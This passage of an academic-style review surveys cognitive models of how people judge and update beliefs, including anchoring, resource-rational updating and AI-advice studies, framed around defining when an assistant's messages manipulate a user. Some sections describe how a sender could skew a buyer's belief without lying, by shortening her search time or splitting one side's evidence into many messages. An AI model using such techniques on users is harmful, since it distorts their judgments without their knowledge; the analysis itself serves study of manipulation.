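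In the second experiment, participants also chose between the gambles before typing anything. Generating outcomes made them more willing to take risks overall, and the share who preferred the 1% chance of £101 rose from 52% to 70%. The experiment had no control group that chose twice without generating outcomes, but in an earlier dataset with the same gambles, people who chose again showed no such shift.

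### What a sender can control

In these models, a sender can influence the receiver's answer by changing the starting point, the cues in the message or the time available, without changing the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

An anchor has more effect when the buyer has less time to search. In the repair example, the questions about $1,000 and $200 produce average answers $190 apart after five steps, $45 apart after ten and less than $3 apart after twenty. A countdown clock that cut the buyer's search from ten steps to five would therefore make the anchor's effect about four times as large. The sender can't control the outcome precisely, because the search is random. After five steps from $1,000, the buyer has a 19% chance of being at $1,000 and a 3% chance of having reached $200. A forecast for one person should therefore give a probability for each possible belief.

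The number of options a question brings to mind can act as a cue, just as examples can. Zhu and colleagues extend the generic prior to questions with several possible answers, where it pulls each estimate toward an equal share. They cite an experiment on how likely Sunday was to be the hottest day of the coming week. Asking whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day encouraged people to think of two outcomes, and their answers leaned toward one half. Asking which day would be the hottest made them think of seven outcomes, and their answers leaned toward one seventh. If Sunday's true chance is one in seven, someone with five independent samples and one imaginary sample per option would say 24% on average in the two-outcome version and 14% in the seven-outcome version.

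More time weakens an anchor, but it doesn't always help. The participants who kept generating outcomes for two minutes produced rare ones too often. An assistant that gives the house buyer plenty of time, but spends it asking what else could go wrong, might leave her more worried about floods than a quick answer would.

A well-meaning sender can use the same methods to reduce these effects. In the repair example, searches from $1,000 and $200 have opposite errors, so their answers average exactly $600 however short the searches are. To get an accurate estimate, an assistant could ask the buyer to think upward from a low figure and then downward from a high one. *Pause before action* (2025) applies the model of Lieder and colleagues to short waits before answering and presents such waits as a simple way to improve judgments.

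Even an honest assistant has to mention some number or example first, so supplying an anchor or cue can't by itself count as manipulation. For a developer who wants to forecast a message's effect, the harder problem is identifying the anchor or cue in ordinary text. The experiments used one explicit number or a short list of examples. An assistant's reply about a boiler may contain a dozen figures, two stories and a warning, and none of these models specifies which of them the buyer's search would start from.

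## Resource-rational updating: how much evidence a limited mind should use

To follow a mental search step by step, a theorist has to know where it starts and which hypotheses lead to which. Resource-rational analysis sometimes requires neither. The theorist asks how good an answer the house buyer could reach with a given amount of thinking, and how much thinking would be worth the effort. For belief change, this approach leads to a formula with only one unknown, the weight the buyer puts on evidence.

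### The method

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, divide the method into five steps. A theorist first states a problem that the mind solves and its ideal solution. She then makes assumptions about which mental operations people could use, how much of the mind's limited resources each one uses, and how much a more accurate answer is worth. From these she derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against resource use, and she compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions are wrong, she revises her assumptions about the problem or the operations and repeats the process until the assumptions are realistic enough.

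The best procedure is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

Each procedure takes time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else. In the anchoring model of Lieder and colleagues, for example, the procedures differ only in how many adjustments a person makes to her estimate.

Lieder and Griffiths think people use good procedures that evolution and learning have already supplied, rather than searching for the best one, which is usually harder than solving the original problem. Such a procedure only has to work well on average over the situations it developed for, so it may work badly in particular cases. A sender who can try out many messages could find those cases.

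Lieder and Griffiths also insist that they assume optimality to generate hypotheses, not to argue that people are rational. Some of these hypotheses fail. For example, Holmes and Cohen compared people with the best possible trade-off in quick perceptual decisions and found that people gather too much information before choosing.

### How many samples are worth drawing

Estimates from repeated judgments suggest that people draw only about three to seven mental samples. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) shows why so few could be enough.

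They consider a choice between two actions, one of which is right. Suppose the house buyer can replace the boiler or keep it, and replacing it is right only if the old boiler would fail, which has a probability of 80%. If she knew that probability, she would replace the boiler and be right 80% of the time. If she instead imagines one boiler and acts on what happens to it, she has an 80% chance of replacing hers and a 20% chance of keeping it, so she is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If she imagines three boilers and goes with the majority, she is right 74% of the time, and with five she is right 77% of the time.

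Vul and colleagues also average over all possible probabilities, treating each as equally common. Their formula gives these results:

| Samples | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 9 | 73% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

The first sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement. Whether more are worth drawing depends on how long they take. Suppose a person makes many such choices, gaining a point for each correct one and losing a point for each mistake. Drawing a sample takes her one unit of time, and carrying out a choice takes five. With one sample per choice, she earns an average of 0.33 points in six units. With three, she earns 0.40 points in eight units, which is a lower rate because the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for the fewer choices she has time to make.

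One sample is best until acting on a choice takes about ten times as long as drawing a sample. Even when acting takes a hundred times as long, the best number under the formula is only nine. If mistakes carry no penalty and drawing a sample takes as long as acting, a person should guess. Vul and colleagues also tried rules that let a person stop early when her samples agree, and the best number of samples was still very low.

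They cite evidence that people do behave as if they draw very few samples. Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to predict quantities such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answers were close to the Bayesian prediction, but individual answers were as spread out as single draws from the posterior would be. The answers could also vary because people know different things about cakes, so this spread is weaker evidence than variation in one person's repeated answers.

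Michael Mozer and colleagues object that a model with two samples per person is a different theory from Bayesian inference rather than an approximation to it. Vul and colleagues reply that a person can choose nearly as well as an ideal Bayesian without knowing the probabilities accurately. That is a good defense of the person's choices, but a definition of manipulation based on beliefs concerns the probabilities she assigns. Someone who imagines one boiler failing may sensibly decide to replace hers and still have a very poor estimate of the risk.

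The result also applies to a long series of choices in which the only drawback of thinking longer is the time it takes. A person buys few houses, and a mistake about one can do far more harm than losing a few minutes to thought, so she should draw many more samples than someone choosing between the bridge and the tunnel on the way to the airport.

### From the cost of changing a belief to a weight on evidence

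Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, measure the cost of thinking by how far a belief moves instead of by the number of samples. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a yes-or-no claim to which two beliefs assign probabilities q and r, it is

D(q‖r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))

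This is zero when q and r are equal and grows as they move apart. Let p be the person's old belief and b the Bayesian posterior. Zhu and colleagues assume that her new belief is the q that minimizes

D(q‖b) + λD(q‖p)

The first term penalizes inaccuracy and the second penalizes changing her mind. The number λ is the price of change, which is lower for a more efficient thinker. For the house buyer, p is 50% and b is 80%. If λ is 1, the two terms have equal weight:

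| New belief | Divergence from 80% | Divergence from 50% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 67% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The best compromise is two-thirds. To find it in general, Zhu and colleagues combine the two divergences into one. Apart from a constant, the sum equals (1 + λ) times the divergence of q from a belief proportional to

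b^(1/(1+λ)) × p^(λ/(1+λ))

A divergence is smallest when the two beliefs are the same, so this is the belief she should adopt. The Bayesian posterior b is itself proportional to the likelihood times p. The old belief therefore appears twice, with exponents that add up to 1, while the likelihood appears only once. The result is

new belief ∝ likelihood^(1/(1+λ)) × old belief

In odds form, with L as the likelihood ratio, this becomes

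new odds = old odds × L^α, where α = 1/(1 + λ)

The exponent α is the evidence weight. If changing her mind takes the buyer no effort, λ is 0, α is 1 and the formula is Bayes' rule. If λ is 1, α is 0.5, so the rust multiplies her odds by 2 instead of 4 and she ends at 67%. With a weight of 0.47, she ends at about 66%.

According to this formula, a limited mind fully uses what it already believes and underuses only the new evidence. This isn't obvious, since one might expect a tired person to lose track of her old belief too.

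*The Bayesian brain*, a chapter in a textbook on computational neuroscience, derives the same rule from a limit on capacity. In this derivation, the mind makes its beliefs as accurate as possible while keeping how much they change on average, over all the signals it might receive, below a maximum. A mind with more capacity has a lower λ.

To minimize the sum directly, the buyer would already have to know the Bayesian posterior, and then she could just adopt it. The formula therefore describes the belief that a good approximation produces, not the steps she takes to reach it. Zhu and colleagues argue that it covers many procedures, as long as more computation moves the belief further. One example is a local search that starts from the old belief. If the buyer starts at 50% and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 80%, she reaches 68% after four steps, about the same as if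 she had given the rust half its proper weight. Independent samples from the posterior don't fit as well, because they give 80% on average however few she draws.

A longer article with the same title, *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (2025, accepted by *Psychological Review*), keeps this explanation of conservatism. It adds predictions that agree with several models of the underlying process, particularly those based on approximate Bayesian inference.

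Because λ can't be negative, the new belief lies between the old one and the Bayesian posterior. The formula can't explain how an alarmed tone moves the buyer's belief to 95%, or why people sometimes overreact to weak evidence. It includes the strength of the evidence but not the tone, the examples or the order of the words.

### What people do with bags of poker chips

Psychologists and economists have measured evidence weights mainly with bags of colored chips. In a typical experiment, one bag might contain 80% red chips and the other 20%. The experimenter picks a bag at random, shows participants a red chip drawn from it and asks how likely it is that the chip came from the mostly red bag. The likelihood ratio is 4 and the prior is 50%, so the Bayesian answer is 80%, as it is for the house buyer.

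When participants see several draws and answer after each one, every answer can serve as the prior for the next. A researcher can then estimate two weights with a regression:

new log-odds = α × log-likelihood ratio + β × old log-odds + error

Bayes' rule requires both α and β to be 1. The theory of Zhu and colleagues also requires β to be 1, but requires α to be between 0 and 1. They tested it on data that Daniel Benjamin collected for a 2019 review. They first averaged the regression results from eight papers, then ran their own regressions on 127 observations from four papers.

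| Analysis | Weight on likelihoods (α) | Weight on priors (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Published regressions | 0.47 (0.46 to 0.48) | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.91) |
| New regressions | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.36) | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.00) |

The narrow ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average weights. They don't show how much the weight varies between experiments or people. Both analyses support the main prediction, that people underuse evidence much more than they underuse their old beliefs. The size of the effect is less certain, since a weight of 0.47 would take the house buyer to 66% but a weight of 0.33 would take her only to 61%.

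The weight of 0.90 on priors is close to 1, but the difference matters if it compounds over repeated messages. Taken literally, it means that someone who is 90% sure of a claim drops to 88% after a message that contains no evidence, and to 68% after ten such messages. The theory doesn't allow for this decline. The decline might not happen outside these experiments, but anyone using the regression to forecast the effect of a long conversation would have to decide whether to include it.

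Zhu and colleagues list other explanations for a low evidence weight, including misjudged likelihoods, difficulty combining several pieces of information, and reluctance to give extreme answers. They add that underusing evidence can be sensible when a person isn't sure she has the right likelihoods. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an even chance that the assistant invented the inspection report, and that an invented report would mention rust 37.5% of the time whatever the state of the boiler. The likelihood ratio then falls from 4 to about 1.9, and an ideal Bayesian would end at 65%, almost the same result as a weight of 0.47 would give. Distrust is a less plausible explanation for experiments in which people watch the chips come out of the bag, but it is a serious alternative whenever an AI system supplies the evidence.

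The experiments are also much simpler than ordinary persuasion. *The Bayesian brain* points out that participants are told all the relevant probabilities and have very few hypotheses to consider. The house buyer, by contrast, has to work out for herself how often sound boilers rust.

If computation limits updating, people should use evidence better as their thinking becomes more efficient. Zhu and colleagues compared their model with two earlier sets of experiments on children and adults, in which the proportion of Bayesian answers rose with age. They simulated eight age groups, lowering the cost of computation in equal steps from 1 for preschoolers to 0.1 for adults, and the proportion of Bayesian answers rose in a similar way. The agreement is only qualitative, and they chose the costs instead of measuring them. Because updating in the model improves as the cost falls, giving older groups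 lower costs guaranteed that it would improve with age.

### One large piece of evidence or several small ones

Suppose the assistant has two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, for a combined ratio of 16. A Bayesian who starts at 50% ends at 94% whether she hears them together or separately. The grouping also makes no difference to a limited mind if λ is the same for every update. With a weight of 0.47, the evidence multiplies the buyer's odds by 3.7 either way, taking her from 50% to 79%.

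The grouping does matter if the buyer has a fixed amount of computation for each update, because stronger evidence requires a larger change from the same amount of computation. In a simulation with computation per update held fixed, Zhu and colleagues found that the weight given to evidence falls as the evidence becomes more informative. The following numbers use invented weights for illustration and assume that the buyer can move her log-odds by at most 0.83 for each piece of evidence.

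| How the evidence arrives | Weight on each piece | Final belief |
|---|---|---|
| One piece with a ratio of 16 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Two pieces with a ratio of 4 | 0.6 | 84% |
| Four pieces with a ratio of 2 | 1 | 94% |

Each piece with a ratio of 2 should move her log-odds by only 0.69, which is within her budget, so she uses all four pieces in full and reaches the Bayesian answer. The exact figures depend on how the budget works. If it limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence and allows her the same first step, the second of the two larger pieces can move her slightly further, to about 87%.

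A sender could exploit such a budget without lying or leaving anything out. Suppose the evidence that the boiler will fail and the evidence that it will last are equally strong, each with a total ratio of 16, so the buyer should end up at 50%. The assistant presents the evidence for failure in four separate messages, which raise her estimate of the chance of failure from 50% to 94%. It then puts all the evidence that the boiler will last into one message, which lowers her estimate only to 87%.

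Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, give a physical reason to expect gradual persuasion to be easier. They treat belief change as a process that wastes energy and argue that rapid changes waste more than gradual ones. According to a result they borrow from thermodynamics, doubling the number of steps halves the minimum energy wasted for a given change. They say it is unclear how much this waste contributes to people's reluctance to change their minds.

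Smaller pieces wouldn't always help. If attending to a message takes effort of its own, the buyer may ignore a finding that seems too minor to think about, and four weak messages could then have less effect than one strong one. It is also unclear what counts as one update in a conversation. Someone who reads a message with four findings may revise her belief after each sentence or only at the end.

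The evidence for a fixed budget is indirect. In a 1966 experiment, Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards found that people gave evidence less weight when each chip was more informative. Cameron Peterson and colleagues had found in 1965 that people also gave evidence less weight when they saw more chips. Zhu and colleagues found a similar decline in the data they reanalyzed, and their simulation reproduces it.

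Cautious reporting could also cause this decline. Suppose a person updates exactly by Bayes' rule but then pulls her answers toward one half, as in the Bayesian sampler. With a correction d of 0.08, near the upper end of the estimates by Sundh and colleagues, she reports 75% when she believes 80%, and 87% when she believes 94%. A researcher who took these answers at face value would calculate an evidence weight of 0.80 for the ratio of 4 and 0.69 for the ratio of 16, even though the person gave the evidence full weight in both cases.

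An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the same chips to one group all at once and to another in small batches, then asking both for a single answer at the end. If people were only reporting cautiously, both groups would give the same average answer. A fixed budget would bring the group that saw batches closer to the Bayesian answer, provided its members updated after each batch. Christoph Kraemer and Martin Weber published an experiment on segregated and aggregated data in 2004. Zhu and colleagues reanalyzed its data but left the result out of their average weight of 0.33 because it had no standard error. They don't report whether people used the segregated evidence better.

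### Can the right cost explain anything?

A theorist who is free to choose the cost of thinking may be able to make almost any error look like the best use of a limited mind. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* shows how much depends on this choice. It models people who watch a series of coin flips and estimate how often the coin lands heads, and compares two costs.

A cost of precision penalizes sharp beliefs about the coin. People with this cost overestimate small probabilities on average, and their error fluctuates because they have a limited memory of past flips. A cost of unpredictability instead penalizes beliefs that leave the outcome uncertain. People with this cost underestimate small probabilities, and their error stays constant.

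If a coin rarely lands heads, a theorist could therefore attribute people's overestimates of how often it does to the first cost and their underestimates to the second. One account predicts fluctuating errors and the other constant ones, so tracking each person's estimates over time could tell them apart, but averaging over many people might not.

The formula for the evidence weight similarly depends on using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a belief moves. Zhu and colleagues concede that this may be the wrong measure, and that more general ones might describe the mind better. Hyland and Albarracin keep the same cost of belief change but add a term for the value people attach to holding a belief, for example because it keeps them in good standing with their friends. Their simulations qualitatively reproduce confirmation bias and growing polarization, which the cost of change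 alone was not meant to explain.

Several commentators on Lieder and Griffiths's article raised this problem. Ma and Woodford objected that theorists have no principled way to choose the constraints and that existing analyses differ widely in what they assume. Bates, Sims and Jacobs proposed a stricter rule, that every constraint be a limit on how much information a mental channel can carry.

Lieder and Griffiths agree that the field needs a better method for identifying constraints. They reject the proposal to allow only one kind of constraint, because limited time and limited working memory are different problems. But they deny that theorists can assume any constraint they like, because resource-rational analysis requires them to base each one on existing evidence or test it. They also think that assuming optimality helps identify constraints. A person's errors may come from limited resources,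 a poor strategy or both, and behavior alone often can't show which. If theorists assume that the person uses the best strategy available, they can infer the person's limits from the errors.

In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) defends optimal models on similar grounds. He suggests that scientists build them partly to find systematic differences between ideal and actual behavior. These differences can lead to previously unknown resource limits, which scientists can then include in the next model.

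This is a reasonable way to do research as long as the new limit also predicts something else; otherwise the theorist has only renamed the error. The work on anchoring comes closer to this standard than the work on evidence weights, because Lieder and colleagues tested whether a heavier penalty for delay makes people adjust less. The equivalent test for evidence weights would be to put people under time pressure, or give them a second task, while they judge the bags of chips. The weight on evidence should fall, and the weight on the old belief should stay close to 1.

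For a manipulation specification, λ also has to be stable enough to estimate in advance. Suppose an assistant plays down the rust and the house buyer ends at 60%. A developer could blame the assistant's wording, or claim that this buyer has a λ of 2.4 and would have stopped at 60% however the assistant had worded it. An independent estimate of her λ, perhaps from her answers about bags of chips, would settle this only if the same λ described how she responds to messages about boilers. Zhu and colleagues estimated average weights across experiments and didn't test whether a person's weight in one task predicts their weight in another.

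## Which models best describe how people judge and update

Researchers built these models mostly to explain biases that psychologists already knew about, so reproducing those biases is a fairly easy test. Newer data are harder to fit, and independent reanalyses are more likely to expose a model's faults. On this evidence, the general idea that people approximate Bayesian inference holds up reasonably well, but every specific version fails in some cases.

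### A generic prior or misread memories

A catalog of heuristics treats each bias as a shift in the answer. To explain why the same person answers a question differently on different occasions, psychologists usually add random error of a constant size. Sundh and colleagues point out that people's answers vary most when the average answer is near 50% and much less near 0% or 100%, which constant error doesn't produce. Sampling produces this pattern without any extra assumption. With ten samples, the share of successes has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points when the event's subjective probability is 50%, and 7 points when it is 5%. A heuristic could match this if its error shrank near 0% and 100%, but then the shrinking would need an explanation.

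It is less clear why sampled answers stay too near one half. Sundh and colleagues' test of means and variances favored a generic prior as the explanation, rather than misread memories, but Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from Zhu and colleagues (2020). Powell's statistical model allowed for participants who rounded to the nearest five or ten, or who occasionally answered at random. Powell then estimated how well each theory would predict new answers. The best theory by this measure was the hybrid that Zhu and colleagues had mentioned, in which people misread some of their memories but think only of frosty days when a question concerns frosty days.

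How researchers treat rounding can affect which theory fits the data better. In the Bayesian sampler, nobody's estimate can fall below d, the correction that the generic prior adds. If people round to the nearest 10% and d is 8 percentage points, the lowest possible answer is 10%, so an answer of 0% is evidence against the model. If d is 4 points, the lowest estimate rounds to 0%, so the same answer is consistent with the model. Sundh and colleagues avoided fitting individual answers for this reason, arguing that the better-fitting theory would depend heavily on what researchers assume about response errors. Their own method needs fewer such assumptions but has to estimate each variance from only three answers, so neither method's result is conclusive.

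The dispute matters little for forecasting average answers, because both theories give the same formula. It matters more for an assistant meant to help. If a generic prior makes the house buyer's estimates conservative, extra time to think would make them less so, because she could draw more samples. Drawing more wouldn't help if the cause is that she misreads a fixed share of her memories.

### Claims and negations that add up to more than one

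Both theories pull a claim and its negation toward one half by equal amounts, so a person's average reports for the two should add up to 1. Newer data contradict this. Any one pair of answers can add up to more or less than 1, but errors in either direction should be equally common. Suppose a person judges the claim from one set of samples and its negation from another set of the same size. Counting successes for the negation is the same as counting failures for the claim, so her answers add up to more than 1 only when the claim comes true more often in the first set than in the second. The reverse is equally likely, so the sum can't exceed 1 more than half the time.

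Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments*, found that it exceeded 1 in 72.1% of cases. Just before the 2020 US presidential election, they recruited US participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept data from 1,162 of them. Each participant made 78 probability judgments about who would win three states, such as Ohio, Missouri and Michigan. They judged single results, combinations of results, and results conditional on others.

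The obvious artifacts don't explain the excess. Participants answered with a slider that started at 50, but reluctance to move it would have pulled both answers toward 50 and their total toward 100. Considering minor candidates would have pushed the total below 100. The wording may matter more. Participants judged "Biden wins Ohio" and "Trump wins Ohio", but never "Biden doesn't win Ohio". Many earlier studies found that the probabilities people give to a claim and its negation add up to about 100, so the excess may occur mainly when a question names a rival outcome. An assistant would be naming a rival outcome if it asked how likely the boiler is to fail and later asked how likely it is to last.

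To explain their results, Huang and colleagues propose the quantum sequential sampler, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory but not its physics. In this model, considering one question can change how a person sees another. Someone judging whether the woman in Tversky and Kahneman's example is both a feminist and a bank teller thinks first about the likelier part, feminism. This makes her being a bank teller seem less far-fetched, and the person can then judge the combination more probable than "bank teller" alone. A parameter sets the strength of this effect, called interference, and when it is zero the person's subjective probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability. Allowing interference significantly improved the model's fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants.

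The model also describes how a subjective probability becomes an answer. The answer starts, on average, at the middle of the 0-to-100 scale and drifts up or down while the person thinks, and she reports where it is when she stops. A separate parameter can shift every answer upward. With invented settings, a subjective probability of 80% might move her answer from 50 to 74, and the 20% for the negation would move it from 50 to 26. Adding 5 points to each gives 79 and 31, which add up to 110.

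The quantum rules don't contribute to this result, because in Huang and colleagues' equations the subjective probabilities of a claim and its negation always add up to 1. The excess comes entirely from the upward push. A sampling model with an asymmetric prior could also produce it. For example, if a person added two imaginary successes and one imaginary failure to ten samples, her average reports for a claim and its negation would add up to 14/13, or 108%. Huang and colleagues fitted a Bayesian sampler with a symmetric prior, so their comparison doesn't rule out this simpler explanation.

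In a conference paper, Huang and colleagues also compared the quantum model with the Bayesian sampler and the noise model on 16 sums that should equal 1. The quantum model did best, both on the average sums and on how they varied with people's scores on a short reasoning test. People with higher scores made fewer errors. But in the election data, participants rated 37% of combinations as more likely than both of their parts. The quantum rules never allow this, so the model could explain these cases only as random variation in people's answers.

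One older finding, from Costello and Watts, held up. When people's estimates for "A and B" and "A or B" were subtracted from the sum of their estimates for A and for B, the biases again roughly canceled. They would also cancel if every estimate were too high by the same amount.

### Weak and strong evidence

Exact Bayes' rule describes simple choices fairly well. In *Who is More Bayesian*, Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed experiments in which a total of 382 people saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and judged which cage they came from. Bayes' rule was the best single model of people's choices, and their decisions were more than 96% as successful as a perfect Bayesian's, although a significant share of people gave too much weight to the evidence or to the prior. However, to choose the right cage, a person only has to think it is more likely than the other, so good choices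 are weak evidence that people's beliefs are accurate.

In Zhu and colleagues' formula for beliefs, people can underuse evidence but never overuse it. This matches the average weights people gave evidence in experiments with bags of chips. But averages can hide overreaction to some kinds of evidence, which Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They reasoned that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but not exactly how far it should move them, so people would overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They found this pattern in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets. The market results make it hard to dismiss the pattern as confusion about an unfamiliar laboratory task.

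One explanation is cognitive imprecision, meaning that people have only a vague sense of quantities, including the strength of evidence. Someone who knows her sense is vague should compromise between the strength she perceives and the strength that evidence usually has. Suppose a typical likelihood ratio is 2 and she gives the two equal weight on a logarithmic scale. She then treats a true ratio of L as if it were √(2L). Starting from 50%, she ends up here:

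| True ratio | Ratio she uses | Bayesian belief | Her belief | Evidence weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 55% | 61% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 67% | 67% | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 80% | 74% | 0.75 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 94% | 85% | 0.63 |

This is still an approximate-Bayesian model, which applies the logic of the Bayesian sampler's generic prior to the strength of evidence instead of to a probability. But it lets a sender push belief higher than the evidence supports by dividing the evidence into small pieces. If the assistant divides evidence with a total ratio of 16 into eight equal hints, each has a ratio of about 1.4, which the buyer treats as 1.7. Her odds reach 64 to 1, or 98%, although the evidence supports only 94%. With a limited budget for each message, dividing the evidence could bring her up to 94% but no higher.

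*Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes that people, because their attention is limited, first build a simplified picture of a situation from its most salient features and then process the information imprecisely. The model predicts overreaction in complex situations and when signals are noisy. If the model is right, a vivid story could change a reader's belief by altering this picture, even if the reader weighed the evidence in the same way as before.

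*A Theory of Learning to Infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman, 2020) proposes a different explanation, that people learn a quick mapping from questions to answers instead of working out each answer from scratch. The mapping is rough because people's capacity is limited, and it works best for the questions they face most often. A doctor who sees some diseases far more often than others, and whose tests are all poor, would learn to rely on how common each disease is and would then underuse an unusually good test. A doctor with excellent tests would learn to rely on them and neglect how common the disease is. In an experiment, changing the mix of questions that participants faced controlled whether they underused the prior or the evidence.

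A rough mapping should also lead people to treat unusually weak or strong evidence too much like ordinary evidence, which would produce the pattern in the table. On this theory, a person's evidence weight depends partly on their experience. A buyer used to reliable assistants might give the rust report more weight than a buyer with the same capacity who is used to unreliable ones.

Whether people underreact or overreact to new information also depends on the type of question. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that people mostly underreact when they infer the likelihood of a state of the world, while surveys of economic forecasts mostly show overreaction. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found both errors in a single experimental setting. Their participants underreacted to signals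 when judging an underlying state and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes, largely because they simplified the two tasks differently.

Suppose a faulty boiler costs $1,000 a year in repairs, a sound one costs nothing, and the house buyer thinks each is equally likely. After the rust report, a Bayesian would put the chance of a fault at 80% and expect to pay $800 a year. The buyer might say 66% but expect to pay $900. No single evidence weight produces both answers, so this finding supports a catalog, which can hold a separate entry for each task. A checker who asked only about the probability of a fault could conclude that the assistant had been too reassuring, while one who asked only about costs could conclude that it had been too alarming.

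### Evidence that moves people the wrong way

Overreaction moves a belief in the right direction, but too far. In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths's article, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues described cases in which people move in the opposite direction from the one Bayes' rule requires. They argued that limited resources can't explain these "anti-Bayesian" cases, since a person who thinks too little should fall short of the Bayesian answer instead of moving away from it.

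Their main example is a 1975 study by Batson. People who believed that Jesus is the Son of God read a fake news article about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that the Bible was a fraud. Those who believed the article became more convinced that Jesus was divine, while the faith of those who didn't believe it stayed the same. The readers whose faith grew had accepted the article, so they don't fit the common Bayesian explanation of such polarization, which is that people infer that the source is unreliable.

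Another example comes from perception, where the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier when people lift them, although larger objects are usually heavier. In one version, people lift a heavy box alone and then together with two light boxes, and report that the single box feels heavier than all three together.

Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that the behavior Mandelbaum describes doesn't undermine Bayesian accounts of belief updating. Beliefs can sometimes move against the evidence under those accounts. In Dasgupta and colleagues' mental search model, for example, a weak argument can backfire. But the news article was strong evidence, at least to the readers who accepted it, so that explanation doesn't apply.

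A model could also include a reward for holding a cherished belief, as Hyland and Albarracin's does. But if the reward only adds a constant to the sum that a person minimizes, it pushes her belief upward at every update, even after a message that contains no evidence. To explain Batson's result, the model would have to let the threat strengthen this push, which would make it more a theory of motivation than of limited computation.

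It is unclear how often this happens outside topics central to a person's identity. Batson's readers also sorted themselves into believers and doubters of the article, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a rule based on effects has to allow for such cases, because an assistant that accurately reported evidence against a cherished belief could leave the user further from the Bayesian answer than before without manipulating them.

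### Learning from AI systems and about them

In studies from 2026, researchers tested updating rules on people who received recommendations from an AI system or learned how reliable one was. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people in the United States photographs of faces in 160 rounds. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process that produces the recommendations.) Participants estimated the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21, received a recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise their estimate. About half had information about how the AI system worked and how accurate it was.

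Participants whose estimates strongly contradicted the recommendation changed them the most, while those who already agreed with it hardly changed theirs. On average, participants stopped responding to an "over 21" recommendation once their own estimate reached about 62%. People who knew the system's accuracy also showed this pattern.

A model that distorts the weights in Bayes' rule can't easily produce this, because a given likelihood ratio changes percentages most near the middle of the scale. Kovach and colleagues compared such a "quasi-Bayesian" model with two alternatives. In the contraction rule, a person moves a fixed part of the way toward some typical belief that fits the recommendation. In weighted inertial updating, she finds the belief closest to her own that is consistent with the message and moves part of the way there. If she reads "more likely over 21" as a probability of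 at least 50% and goes half the way, her estimates compare with Bayes' rule as follows:

| Estimate before | Inertial updating | Bayes' rule with a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 18% |
| 40% | 45% | 57% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Both alternatives predicted average beliefs in unseen data better than the quasi-Bayesian model did. Weighted inertial updating has only one free parameter, compared with three for the quasi-Bayesian model and four for the contraction rule. When the researchers fitted the models to each person separately, the contraction rule did about as well as a version of inertial updating with a personal threshold, and both beat the quasi-Bayesian model. Individuals were less uniform than the averages suggest, and only 44% passed the tests for all the patterns the researchers had identified.

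Inertial updating, like the resource-rational formula, penalizes movement away from the old belief. But it treats the message as a limit on what the recipient may believe instead of as evidence with a likelihood ratio. This makes sense when a message gives only a verdict, because the recipient often doesn't know the ratio.

A Bayesian might also learn little from a system that agrees with her if she thinks it is responding to the same features of the face. When Kovach and colleagues relaxed the quasi-Bayesian model to allow for this, it could fit almost any pattern, except for people who start at 0% or 100%. Under Bayes' rule such people never change their estimate, but in the data some did.

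Which model describes people best also depends on the task. Kovach and colleagues cite research by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists received AI predictions about X-rays. A quasi-Bayesian model outperformed 11 alternatives, and the radiologists gave the AI's advice too little weight compared with their own opinion.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how people update their beliefs about the AI system itself. In the experiment, 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, they learned whether the assistant had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimates moved in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but only about half as far. Opinions also carried over between tasks.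 A participant who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the assistant started the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher.

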